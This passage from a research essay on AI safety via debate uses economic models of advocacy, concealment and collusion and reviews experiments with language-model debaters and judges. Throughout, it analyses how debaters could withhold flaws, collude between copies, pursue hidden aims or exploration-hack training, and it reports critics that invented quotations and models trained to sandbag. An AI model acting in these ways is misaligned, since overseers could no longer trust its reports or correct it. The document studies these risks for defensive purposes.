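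*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) formalizes the model. Each reason exists with probability α, independently of the other. Looking for one takes effort K and succeeds with probability q if the reason exists, so the chance of finding it is x = αq. The council cannot see how hard anyone looked. It can understand the evidence it sees, but it cannot enforce a contract that depends on that evidence, because outsiders could not verify what was found. They can verify the decision, so the council pays according to what it decides.

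Let α = 0.5 and q = 0.8, so x = 0.4, and let each search cost 12. The council hires one investigator and offers 50 if the limit changes in either direction. Looking for one reason produces a change with probability 0.4, so the investigator expects to earn 20 and keep 8 after paying for the search. Looking for both produces a change only if exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The investigator then expects to earn 24 but spends 24 on the searches. The investigator does better by looking for only one reason, because a second find would cancel out the first.

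A larger payment can solve this, but it is expensive. If w is the payment, the second search is worth making only when x(1 − 2x)w is at least K, which here means a payment of at least 150. The investigator would then expect to earn 72 for effort worth 24. If x rises to 0.5, the second search adds nothing to the chance of a change, and no payment is large enough. A payment of 150 also works only if the investigator commits to both searches in advance, because someone who has already found the accident record can only lose by asking about ambulances.

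Now suppose the council hires two advocates and pays one only if the limit goes down and the other only if it goes up. Each advocate is paid if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has probability x(1 − x) = 0.24. An advocate who doesn't search earns nothing. The lowest payment that makes searching worthwhile is K/[x(1 − x)], or 50. The council expects to pay 24 in total, which just covers the two searches. It would have had to pay one investigator 72 for the same evidence.

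The council also learns something when an advocate presents no reason. Before anyone looks, there is a 50% chance that a good reason to raise the limit exists. If the advocate for raising it has searched properly and found none, the chance falls to α(1 − q)/(1 − αq), or one in six, and the council can lower the limit with some confidence. But if the advocate was always going to keep quiet, the chance is still 50%. Sandbagging does damage because the council mistakes this silence for the result of an honest search and acts as though the chance were one in six.

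### What advocates hide

Real advocates can conceal evidence, though Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can. Suppose the advocate for a lower limit has found the accident record and then hears about the ambulances. Disclosing both facts leaves the limit unchanged and earns nothing. Concealing the ambulances earns 50 if the other advocate misses them, which happens one time in five, so the expected payment is 10. The law students whom Lind and colleagues paid as advocates kept quiet in much this way.

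A single investigator whose pay depended on the decision would have a motive to hide evidence, and no opponent to find what was missing. An investigator on a fixed salary would have no reason to hide evidence or to search for it. Opposing advocates also have a motive to hide evidence, but hiding it does harm only where the other side misses the same evidence.

How much harm it does also depends on the judge. Beniers and colleagues describe earlier work by the economists Milgrom and Roberts, who compared sophisticated and naive decision-makers. Sophisticated decision-makers understand the advocates' motives and grow suspicious when expected evidence is absent. Naive ones know only what somebody chooses to reveal, so they gain the most from hearing people with conflicting interests. The judge in AI debate is less capable than the debaters and may often be in the naive position, so it is important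 that the debaters' interests really do conflict.

If both advocates search over the same period, one may find evidence early. The other can then at best restore the status quo, and will give up unless the council pays for that result too. But an advocate can sometimes collect this payment without doing any work. Beniers and colleagues show that the council can avoid this waste by having the advocates search in turn. It then knows what the first one found and can reward the second for whichever result would show that the further search made a difference. However, searching in turn means a slower decision or a shorter search.

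The promoter of the faith worked in this order, writing his objections after reading the case for the candidate. AI debaters also take turns, but their reward usually depends only on who wins. A debater who is almost certain to lose therefore gains very little from a sound objection that narrows the margin without changing the result.

The argument for advocates assumes that searching takes effort. A language model may already have the arguments for both sides, in which case rewarding it for winning might encourage slanted presentation without producing more evidence. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried a cooperative alternative in which the models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed and examined the evidence for it together, instead of defending fixed positions. Non-expert models that judged the results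 were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

This is a reason to doubt that opposition is always the best way to get information out of capable models. But cooperation works only if the models report what they find. If both have the same reason to withhold something, a cooperative format rewards neither for exposing it.

### The price of silence

An advocate who has found good evidence may still accept something in return for withholding it. Tirole (1985) studied this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1986, using a model of an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts arrive, so the supervisor inspects a sample and reports on it.

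If the owner controls every payment, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed salary, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the supervisor's report. This fails once the worker can secretly reward the supervisor. A supervisor on a fixed salary gains nothing by reporting a fault, so even a small bribe is enough to prevent a report. In one of Tirole's examples, the owner learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire a supervisor.

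Let r be what the supervisor gains from the owner by reporting a fault, and b what the worker loses if it is reported. The worker will pay up to b for silence, so the supervisor will report honestly only if r is greater than b. Suppose the worker would lose 40. If the supervisor's bonus for reporting is 30, a bribe of 35 leaves each of them 5 better off. If the bonus is 41, it exceeds the most the worker would pay.

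The owner could instead cut the worker's penalty to 25, so a bonus of 26 would be enough, but the worker would then have less reason to avoid faults. Tirole concludes that the threat of secret deals limits the incentives an organisation can use. A large bonus also rewards a supervisor for inventing faults if the owner can't check them.

A bribe need not involve money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied French public bodies and found that foremen usually sided with their workers and gave their superiors unreliable information. People who work together for years can return each other's favours, which makes an unwritten deal easier to keep. The Polish couples whom Benedict XIV condemned put their deals in writing, and the penalty for appealing lowered r directly.

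A supervisor can also collude with the person being supervised by agreeing not to inspect. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two types of collusion in a model of hierarchical agency*, distinguish this from an agreement to misreport what the supervisor has found. They show that the owner can ignore the danger of an agreement not to inspect if inspection is cheap and likely to turn something up. Such an agreement is hard to investigate afterwards because there is no concealed finding to discover.

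Collusion can even make adding a second expert harmful. In *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise*, Gromb and Martimort (2007) consider an investor who will back a risky project only if two tests of it are both favourable. One expert can run both tests, or two experts can run one each. The experts can lie about their results, and the investor can't make them pay for mistakes.

With two honest experts, the investor can check each report against the other. The cheapest contract pays the experts only when their reports agree. If the project goes ahead, it must also succeed for them to be paid. But rewarding agreement gives the experts a reason to agree on something false, much like the shared reward for debaters that Irving and colleagues rejected.

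The table shows how much the investor has to pay on top of the cost of the experts' effort. It applies Gromb and Martimort's formulas to a project with a 50% chance of success, tests that are right 80% of the time and an effort cost of 3 per test.

| Who can collude | One expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 12.5 |
| The experts, when deciding whether to run the tests | 60 | 31.25 |
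| The investor with either expert, to avoid paying the other | 60 | 20 |
| The experts, after seeing their results, and also the investor with either expert | 60 | 100 |

In the last case, the investor can no longer base pay on whether the reports agree, only on the project's outcome. One expert is then cheaper than two. This reversal depends on the investor never learning how a rejected project would have turned out. If the investor sometimes does learn this, Gromb and Martimort find that two experts are best in all these cases.

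### The price of silence in a debate

Under a zero-sum reward, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, no agreement can increase both debaters' rewards. If they collude, it must be for something they value other than the reward.

A model can value something in this sense without having feelings. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that an AI system's "preferences" can be shorthand for consistent behaviour. An outside value could be a model's tendency to keep a certain fact from humans even when doing so lowers its reward.

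Suppose a debater gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and knows of a flaw in its opponent's argument. If it discloses the flaw, it wins with probability 0.9, and its expected reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it stays silent, it wins with probability 0.4, and its expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Silence lowers its expected reward by 1.0, so it will stay silent only if it gains more than 1.0 from silence outside the debate. In general, if the rewards are s and −s, silence lowers the expected reward by 2s times the difference between the two chances of winning.

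Doubling the stakes, so that a win scores +2 and a loss −2, raises what a debater gives up by staying silent to 2.0. A debater with an outside value of 1.5 would stay silent at the original stakes but speak up at the new ones. This is the same remedy as a larger bonus for Tirole's supervisor.

It works only if the judge can recognise the flaw. In the table, the chance of winning in silence stays at 0.4 while the judge's response to disclosure varies.

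| Chance of winning after disclosure | Cost of silence, stakes of 1 | Cost of silence, stakes of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

When the judge barely understands the objection, an outside value of just over 0.1 is enough to keep the debater silent. When the judge doesn't understand it at all, the debater loses nothing by staying silent, whatever the stakes. In the last row, the judge mistakes a sound objection for quibbling and marks the debater down, so a debater who only wants to win will keep quiet, and higher stakes strengthen that incentive.

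Carro and colleagues found that judges who began with less confidence benefited more from debate. Pointing out a flaw may therefore help a debater more when the judge is still undecided.

### A pact between two debaters

So far only one debater has had a choice. When it discloses the flaw, it gains 1.0 and its opponent loses 1.0, so r and b in Tirole's condition are equal. The condition requires r to be greater than b, which a zero-sum reward can never achieve because raising the stakes raises both equally.

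The opponent cannot hand over part of its reward within a debate, but debaters who meet repeatedly could take turns keeping quiet about a flaw. Over two debates, each would give up 1.0 in reward and get 1.0 back. The pact would leave neither worse off than an open contest, so even a tiny benefit from outside the debates could make it worthwhile.

The judge is protected because each debater can do better by breaking a pact of silence. It can accept the other's silence and then disclose the next flaw anyway, which gains it 1.0, or 2.0 at the higher stakes. A zero-sum reward therefore works by making a pact hard to trust. That protection is weakest between copies of one model if each can expect the other to choose as it does. A model that added its two copies' rewards together would always get zero, so it would have no reason to prefer a real debate to a staged one.

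Bergemann and colleagues are more optimistic about competition. They study AI agents with unknown aims and abilities, which can hide an ability they have but cannot fake one they lack. In one example, a designer links two agents' rewards so that each agent's gain from an action depends on what the other does. If the designer knows roughly what form the agents' biases can take, the linked rewards reveal those biases and lead to nearly ideal behaviour.

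Another example from Bergemann and colleagues shows that a designer can bring about any outcome if the agents hold distinct beliefs about each other and the designer can raise rewards freely and without limit. They treat this as a benchmark, not a practical plan. Copies of one model might not hold distinct beliefs, and a very large reward helps only if the person setting it can tell good behaviour from bad.

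A debater may also be able to serve a hidden aim without giving up any reward. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) defines a debater's total payoff as U = Φ + λΨ, where Φ measures success in the debate, Ψ measures success at the hidden aim, and λ is the weight the debater gives to that aim. The outside value in the flaw example corresponds to λΨ. Suppose two truthful arguments each win with probability 0.9, but one of them also advances the hidden aim. The debater will prefer that one however small λ is, because choosing it doesn't reduce the chance of winning.

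The judge in that case reaches the right verdict but may still form a slanted picture. Holland and colleagues prove that small biases can leave the result of a debate unchanged while conveying extra information to the judge, and that the amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for discrepancies that persist across rounds, which limits a debater's freedom to introduce such biases but gives the verifier more work. In their analysis, only one debater has the hidden aim. Two debaters who shared it would presumably have more freedom, because neither would have a reason to object to the other's slant.

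### Rewards for things a model never tries

Economic models describe people who know what reward each choice would bring. In reinforcement learning, a language model instead learns by making many attempts at a task, which the developer scores. Training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely, so a reward for something the model never tries has no effect.

If the debater that could gain 1.0 by disclosing a flaw does so in 1% of its attempts, 10,000 practice debates will include about 100 disclosures, and their higher scores will make disclosure more common. If the reward is the same but the debater discloses only once in a million attempts, there is only about a 1% chance that 10,000 debates will include even one disclosure.

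Doubling the stakes does not help, because the larger reward would go unclaimed too. Some widely used training methods also rescale rewards according to how much they vary, so doubling every reward leaves the training unchanged.

A model might fail to try something by chance, through lack of ability, or on purpose, which is called exploration hacking. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to underperform deliberately on chosen tasks and found that these models could resist further training meant to restore the skill. However, monitoring could detect the models, and training on example answers quickly restored the skill. Because the researchers trained this behaviour in, their result shows that it is possible but not how often it would arise by itself.

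Debate makes the problem harder to see. In many kinds of training, developers can at least notice when a model's score stops rising earlier than expected. When two copies of a model debate for a zero-sum reward, their average score is zero no matter how many flaws they expose.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate, and the argument has four main claims:

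- The debaters have learned to play the game about as well as they can.
- Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
- The share stays small once the agent is at work, because debate training continues.
- The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the errors are not random and that the agent uses each one to do as much damage as possible. Suppose serious harm would take 50 bad actions and the agent takes 1,000 actions before the company resets its computers. The error rate would then have to stay below 5%. This reasoning works only where a single mistake does little damage.

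Exploration matters most for the first claim. Developers can see when training has stopped producing improvements, but this shows only that small changes in the debaters' behaviour no longer help. The safety case needs the stronger condition that neither debater could gain much by any change of policy, which Buhl and colleagues call an approximate global equilibrium. The silent debater in the earlier example is not in such an equilibrium, because it could gain 1.0 by speaking up, but training could still settle on silence if the debater never tried speaking.

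Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. One advantage is that a developer could provide this evidence without defining scheming or reading a model's intentions. But they call the lack of a robust guarantee "a major gap" in the argument. They also describe their view that exploration hacking is the main obstacle at this stage as "mostly a hunch", and they leave the space for supporting evidence blank.

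Buhl and colleagues have some early ideas. A developer could freeze one debater, Alice, and train the other, Bob, to beat her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't overlooking much better strategies. But this test works only if Bob tries to win. If he avoids the same objections that Alice does, her reward will hold up and the result will look reassuring. Buhl and colleagues also suggest predicting how much reward further exploration would bring, or using a trusted model to estimate it. They strongly expect that developers will also need new ways to examine a model's internal workings.

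An exploration guarantee would not make up for a poor judge. If the judge can't recognise a flaw, a debater who withholds it loses no reward and would pass the test. The second claim has to cover this case. To support it, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical process that explores every possible argument and reply and has a judge assess each line. Nobody could run that process in practice, but a debate between strong players should give nearly the same answer, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence of which moves were best.

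A debater may build an argument so complicated that neither side can locate its error with the computing power they have, even though both know there is one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. An opponent that fails to point out the error isn't sandbagging, because it has no specific flaw to disclose.

Buhl and colleagues rely on a version of debate meant to defeat this tactic, in which Alice breaks her answer into smaller claims and Bob gives each one a probability. The method works only on problems whose overall answer does not change when those probabilities shift slightly. On other problems it gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful.

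*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler version that handles the same class of problems with a stronger guarantee, based on dominant strategies, which remain best whatever the opponent does. A debater whose dominant strategy is honest would not earn more reward by colluding with a dishonest opponent. But the theorem covers only reward, so it does not rule out a debater that values something else more than the reward it would lose by staying silent, or one that never tries the honest strategy in training.

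Debate training involves too many debates for people to judge them all, so Buhl and colleagues expect a model to stand in for the human judges. They warn that this model might deliberately misrepresent what the humans would have decided, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. A zero-sum reward gives the losing debater a reason to complain about such a verdict, but the complaint will achieve nothing if it goes to the same judge.

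## Experiments with AI debaters assigned a side

Economic models let us work out what a debater would gain by holding back, but not how a real language model argues when assigned a side it would not have picked. Psychologists studied the same question in people by comparing assigned dissenters with sincere ones. Carro and colleagues (2025) did something similar with language models, first recording each model's opinion and then having it argue both for and against that opinion.

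### Beliefs measured before the debate

Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions that have no answer key. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question five times, and the researchers treated each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145.

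Here, a belief is only a stable answer, and Carro and colleagues call their measure of it relatively weak. The measure is still enough to tell whether a debater is arguing for or against the answer it would otherwise give.

Every pair of models debated every question twice, switching sides the second time. The debaters wrote each round's arguments simultaneously, without seeing what the other was writing for that round. Each had three turns of about 200 words. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model instructed to stay objective. It read each debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped, so the six pairs produced 24 judgments per question.

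Carro and colleagues found that all four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own belief, as measured by the researchers. They compared debaters using Elo ratings, in which a debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). Overall, o3 was rated 111 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88, which gives o3 a 76% chance of winning a debate between them. The researchers also rated each model as two separate players, one arguing for its belief and one arguing against it. The player arguing for its belief always had the higher rating. Advisers who faced no opponent also won more often when they argued for their belief, whether they chose their side or were assigned it.

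GPT-5-chat, another OpenAI model, compared arguments that the same debater had made for and against its own belief on a question. It tended to rate the losing arguments, those against the belief, as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Those arguments also attacked the opponent more. Similarly, the law students whom Lind and colleagues paid as advocates searched hardest when they had the weak side. So the AI experiment showed no sign that models made less effort for a side they disagreed with, although nothing in it gave them a reason to.

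Carro and colleagues suggest that lying is mentally demanding for people and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that the less popular answer to a moral question needs more defending.

The comparison with people is inexact. Nemeth's groups read the same words from assigned and sincere dissenters, so they could respond differently only because they knew who was sincere. Carro and colleagues never told the judge what the debaters believed, so any difference in the judge's response had to come from the debaters' words or the side they argued.

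### A judge with opinions of its own

Carro and colleagues found that AI debaters lost more often when they argued against their own beliefs. They count this as a form of lying, so they think their results support the assumption behind AI debate that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

But the judge's verdicts depended heavily on which side a debater defended. In the simultaneous debates, the judge picked the same side in 84.5% of its judgments on a question, or about 20 out of 24. Every model defended both sides equally often against every opponent, so a judge who always chose the more skilful debater would have split its verdicts evenly. A judge who tossed a coin would have given the more favoured side about 58% of the verdicts by chance.

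Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role, but they did not measure those beliefs. If the judge usually shared the debaters' opinions, that alone could give debaters a large advantage when they defended what they believed. Suppose that belief has no effect on how well a model argues, that both debaters in each pair hold the same view, and that the judge's usual side matches that view on a share p of the questions. Debaters defending their belief would then win 0.845p + 0.155(1 − p) of the time, which is 64% if p is 0.7 and 78% if p is 0.9.

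A high value of p is plausible because the judge and one of the debaters came from the same company, and because removing the questions on which a model wavered probably left many with an easy answer. The published examples include whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they do not have and whether a judge should take a bribe. On such questions, one side also has better arguments, which would help anyone who defended it.

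An experimenter could separate belief from these other influences by using questions on which two models disagree. Suppose model A believes X and model B believes Y. Both models argue both sides against the same third model, in front of the same judge. If W(A, X) is how often A wins when defending X, the effect of belief is half of

[W(A, X) − W(B, X)] + [W(B, Y) − W(A, Y)].

The judge's leaning towards X raises W(A, X) and W(B, X) equally, so it cancels out. A difference in skill also cancels out. If A is ten points better than B on both sides, the first bracket gains ten points and the second loses ten. Recording the judge's own answers beforehand would also show how much its opinion matters. A stricter experiment would train two copies of one model to hold opposite beliefs, assigned at random.

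Even if debaters really are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, this would not necessarily favor the truth. If every available model holds the same false belief, the debater defending it would be more persuasive. The 2025 study had no answer key, so it could not measure how often this happens.

### Speaking order and the choice of a side

Carro and colleagues also ran sequential debates, in which the second debater reads the first one's argument before replying in the same round. This gives the second debater an advantage, because it can always respond to the latest argument and nobody can answer its last one. In five of the six pairings, each with 290 debates, the second debater won well over half. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

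The two debaters differed in more than speaking order. The opener chose its side, and the second speaker had to take the other. Before choosing, the opener read a false description of the judge's personality, which the researchers had written to conflict with the opener's own belief. For example, a model that put duty ahead of revenge would read that the judge was vindictive and sympathetic to vigilantes.

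Models often switched to the side that the imaginary judge would like. This left the second speaker with the side the opener had believed in, which was probably also the side the real judge leaned towards. Some of the second speaker's advantage may therefore come from having the better side. Swapping the speakers does not remove this advantage if both models make the same choice when they open. To measure the effect of order alone, an experimenter would have to assign the sides and have each debater argue each side both first and second.

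When the researchers gave no description of the judge, the models rarely argued against their measured beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as single advisers, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent. The researchers had told the models that their goal was to convince the judge, so switching was a sensible way to follow the instructions. But the switching also means that letting a debater choose its side does not make it sincere. In the 2018 design by Irving and colleagues, where debaters choose their own answers, a debater that knows its judge's prejudices may choose an answer that fits those prejudices.

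### Judges who already hold a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in another 448 a single copy argued an assigned side. The models could cite sources, and the judges could ask them questions over three rounds.

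The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues also report that mainstream judges ended up 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after hearing a single adviser, but about half of that gap comes from judges who became less accurate after hearing the adviser. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance.

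The two groups began with nearly the same accuracy, so the sceptics' general opinions had not misled them much on these claims. The study was therefore a fairly easy test of whether debate can correct a false belief. Carro and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by choosing statements that people with a mistaken general belief were likely to get wrong. Human judges who saw a debate started below 50% accuracy and improved by 16 points. With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

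AI judges can become more entrenched after a debate. Carro and colleagues told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about the topic. These copies were right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Copies told to hold the true belief rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. The same debates moved each group further in the direction of its belief, much as Nemeth's participants bolstered their positions after hearing a devil's advocate. Other models responded differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it judged with a false belief. The researchers also told the judges to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the models may have differed in how they balanced two conflicting instructions rather than in how open they were to argument.

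### Assigned sides against chosen ones

Assigning sides can also make a single adviser look worse than it is. Rahman and colleagues had the adviser argue for the truth in about half the sessions and against it in the rest. Their detailed results imply that judges were right 84% of the time after hearing an adviser argue for the truth and 37% of the time after hearing one argue against it. Both groups started at about 61%, so the adviser moved judges by similar amounts whether or not it was right.

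If an adviser defended the truth with probability p and was equally persuasive, judges would be right about 0.84p + 0.37(1 − p) of the time, which equals debate's 70% when p is about 0.7. An adviser that chose its own answer, and chose correctly more often than that, might therefore help judges more than two assigned debaters would. The calculation doesn't apply to an adviser that tries to mislead, which is the case debate is meant to guard against.

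Earlier researchers had tried both arrangements. Khan and colleagues (2024) assigned sides in debates about a text that only the debaters could read, and found that debate helped weaker models judge correctly. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried open debate, in which one debater chooses its side and the other has to oppose it. They found that when debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The two studies differed in more than the assignment of sides, so they can't show which arrangement is better.

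Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave debaters more freedom. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it, and a critic could choose whether to agree. The researchers compared this with a single adviser defending its own answer. They did not force the adviser to defend a falsehood, so that could not explain any advantage for debate.

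Debate still helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges out of 100, giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Scores rose by 14 points with either Qwen3.5-122B or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the debater, and by about 16 with Claude Opus 4.6. The judge in each of these pairings was a weaker model from the same company as the debater. A simpler prompt halved the gain for Qwen3.5-122B. Scores hardly changed in the other two pairings, which had gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-35B as debaters.

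In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the others, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's disagreement instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that an opponent helps only if it has knowledge the judge lacks and the judge uses it. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

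A critic who is free to agree is no longer an appointed contrarian, but its agreement gives the judge more information than silence from a critic who must always object. However, the scoring that Elasky and colleagues describe allows both debaters to win. If developers used it for training, a proposer and critic could both be rewarded for agreeing on a convincing falsehood. Irving and colleagues rejected shared rewards because of this problem.

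### Debaters who drift into agreement

Carro and colleagues forbade debaters to concede in their 2025 study and required them to keep to a consistent line in their 2026 study, so neither study can show how long models stay opposed without such rules. Most evidence on that comes from a different kind of experiment, also called debate, in which several models discuss a problem and try to improve their answers together.

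In these discussions, models often agree too readily. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes debaters that abandon correct answers to agree with other debaters' incorrect ones. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites experiments by Wynn and others in which accuracy fell as discussion went on, even when strong models outnumbered weak ones.

Agreement does little harm when models usually give up wrong answers for right ones, and Carro and colleagues found that whether they do depends on who is in the group. In 2026 they had panels of AI judges read a debate and then discuss it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer in 16.5% of cases and adopted one in 8.6%. In panels that mixed models from different companies, they gave up a correct answer in 11.1% of cases and adopted one in 27.8%. The mixed panels also had different fictional personalities,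 so the improvement may not come from the models alone. The study tested judges rather than debaters, but its results are a reason for caution about staging a debate between copies of one model.

In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) had groups of models discuss how to respond to harmful requests. The models' answers often overlapped, so the researchers added a "Devil" agent that challenges every response, safe or not, and an "Angel" agent that supports it. They also kept a separate evaluator, because models that share a flawed belief may be unable to correct one another. Discussion reduced unsafe responses by up to 17.7% on one standard test, but this figure doesn't isolate the Devil's contribution.

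Models can drift into agreement without colluding to hide anything from the judge. In most of these discussions, the models also had no reward for winning and often had no judge to persuade, so the discussions are weak evidence of how debaters with both would behave.

### Models trained to win

Training against an opponent gives a debater a reason not to agree. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, assigning each debater the wrong answer half the time. This was an early success, as previous attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' accuracy.

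Kenton and colleagues did not formally assign sides in their 2026 experiments with a solver and a critic. One version of the critic's instructions said that its main duty was to the truth and told it to confirm correct solutions. But the reward favoured arguing against the solver, because each debater received its share of the judge's eight votes on a solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If the critic conceded and all eight votes went to the solver, the critic would receive nothing.

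Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because the reward overrode the instructions. A second set of instructions, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, produced the same behaviour. The critic learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic regularly invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. A judge learns very little from an objection if the trained critic would have objected to any solution.

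Even so, this biased critic raised the solver's peak accuracy on new problems from 72.6% without a critic to 74.7%. Training with the answer key, which debate is meant to make unnecessary, reached 77.3%. The critic spoke last in these debates. Letting the solver reply made no difference with the normal judge but helped with the weakened one, which suggests that speaking order matters more when a judge can't check claims itself.

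Presentation can sway human judges too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about detective stories with known culprits. Changing one side's style of argument moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the right suspect. The study used only debates in which the change had swayed at least one AI judge, so style may have less effect in an ordinary debate, though a debater trained to win could learn which styles work.

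Some researchers reward models for helping each other instead. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to answer users and another to give it feedback on safety. The feedback model's reward depended on how much its advice raised the answer's score. On one test, unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6%.

The cooperative methods of Zhang and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues avoid pressuring the critic to object to everything, but someone still has to know whether the critic is right. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded improvement without also requiring an accurate assessment of the original answer, the feedback model's assessments got worse during training. They used a separate AI judge as the standard of accuracy.

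### Collusion and holding back

None of these experiments shows whether trained debaters would collude, or withhold an important objection, when they had something to gain from it. Kenton and colleagues came closest by telling the solver to give wrong answers and, in one set of experiments, also telling the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. If both models had obeyed, the critic would have endorsed the solver's mistakes. At first the critic did sometimes accept obviously faulty mathematics.

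Training largely overcame these instructions. The solver went back to solving problems correctly and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. The critic stopped cooperating with the solver but kept inventing errors. The judge, which the researchers had weakened for this experiment, became less reliable.

This is encouraging evidence that a reward for winning can break up an arrangement that models entered only because someone told them to. Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild test and leave learned misbehaviour to future work. An instruction in a prompt is probably easier to override than a tendency learned in earlier training. Models can also deliberately underperform, and through exploration hacking they could avoid ever trying the behaviour that a debate reward is meant to strengthen.

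The debaters in the 2025 studies by Carro and Rahman, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that Kenton and colleagues trained, are now well behind the best models available. A stronger model might argue equally well for either side, which would remove any advantage from sincerity. It might also be better at recognising that its opponent is a copy of itself. Carro and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings will hold for highly capable AI.

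Even when the correct answer is known, it is hard to tell why a critic failed to expose an error. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to persuade. A critic may therefore correctly classify an answer as wrong but fail to convince the judge, despite trying. Someone who saw only the verdicts would have difficulty distinguishing this from a critic holding back.

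## Which institutional safeguards could carry over to AI debaters

A judge who can't tell why a critic kept quiet can still set rules that make silence harder to keep or easier to notice. Churches and courts have used appeals, oaths and outside investigators for this purpose, and competition authorities have similar rules against price-fixing. The main published proposal for adapting such rules to AI is *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), which sorts the measures into five categories and suggests a version of each for groups of AI agents.

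| Category | Use among people and companies | Version for AI agents | Evidence they describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, prison, bans from public contracts | Lower rewards, loss of tools, exclusion | A simulation of pricing programs |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first cartel member to confess | Immunity or a bounty for an agent that reports collusion | A theoretical design for pricing programs |
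| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical checks for suspicious bids | Full logs, overseer agents, random audits | Checks that picked out human cartels |
| Market design | Sealed bids, help for new competitors | Less communication, a wider mix of models | A study of pricing by language models |
| Governance | Independent observers, staff rotation | Separate oversight teams, rotated models, gradual release | No experiment |

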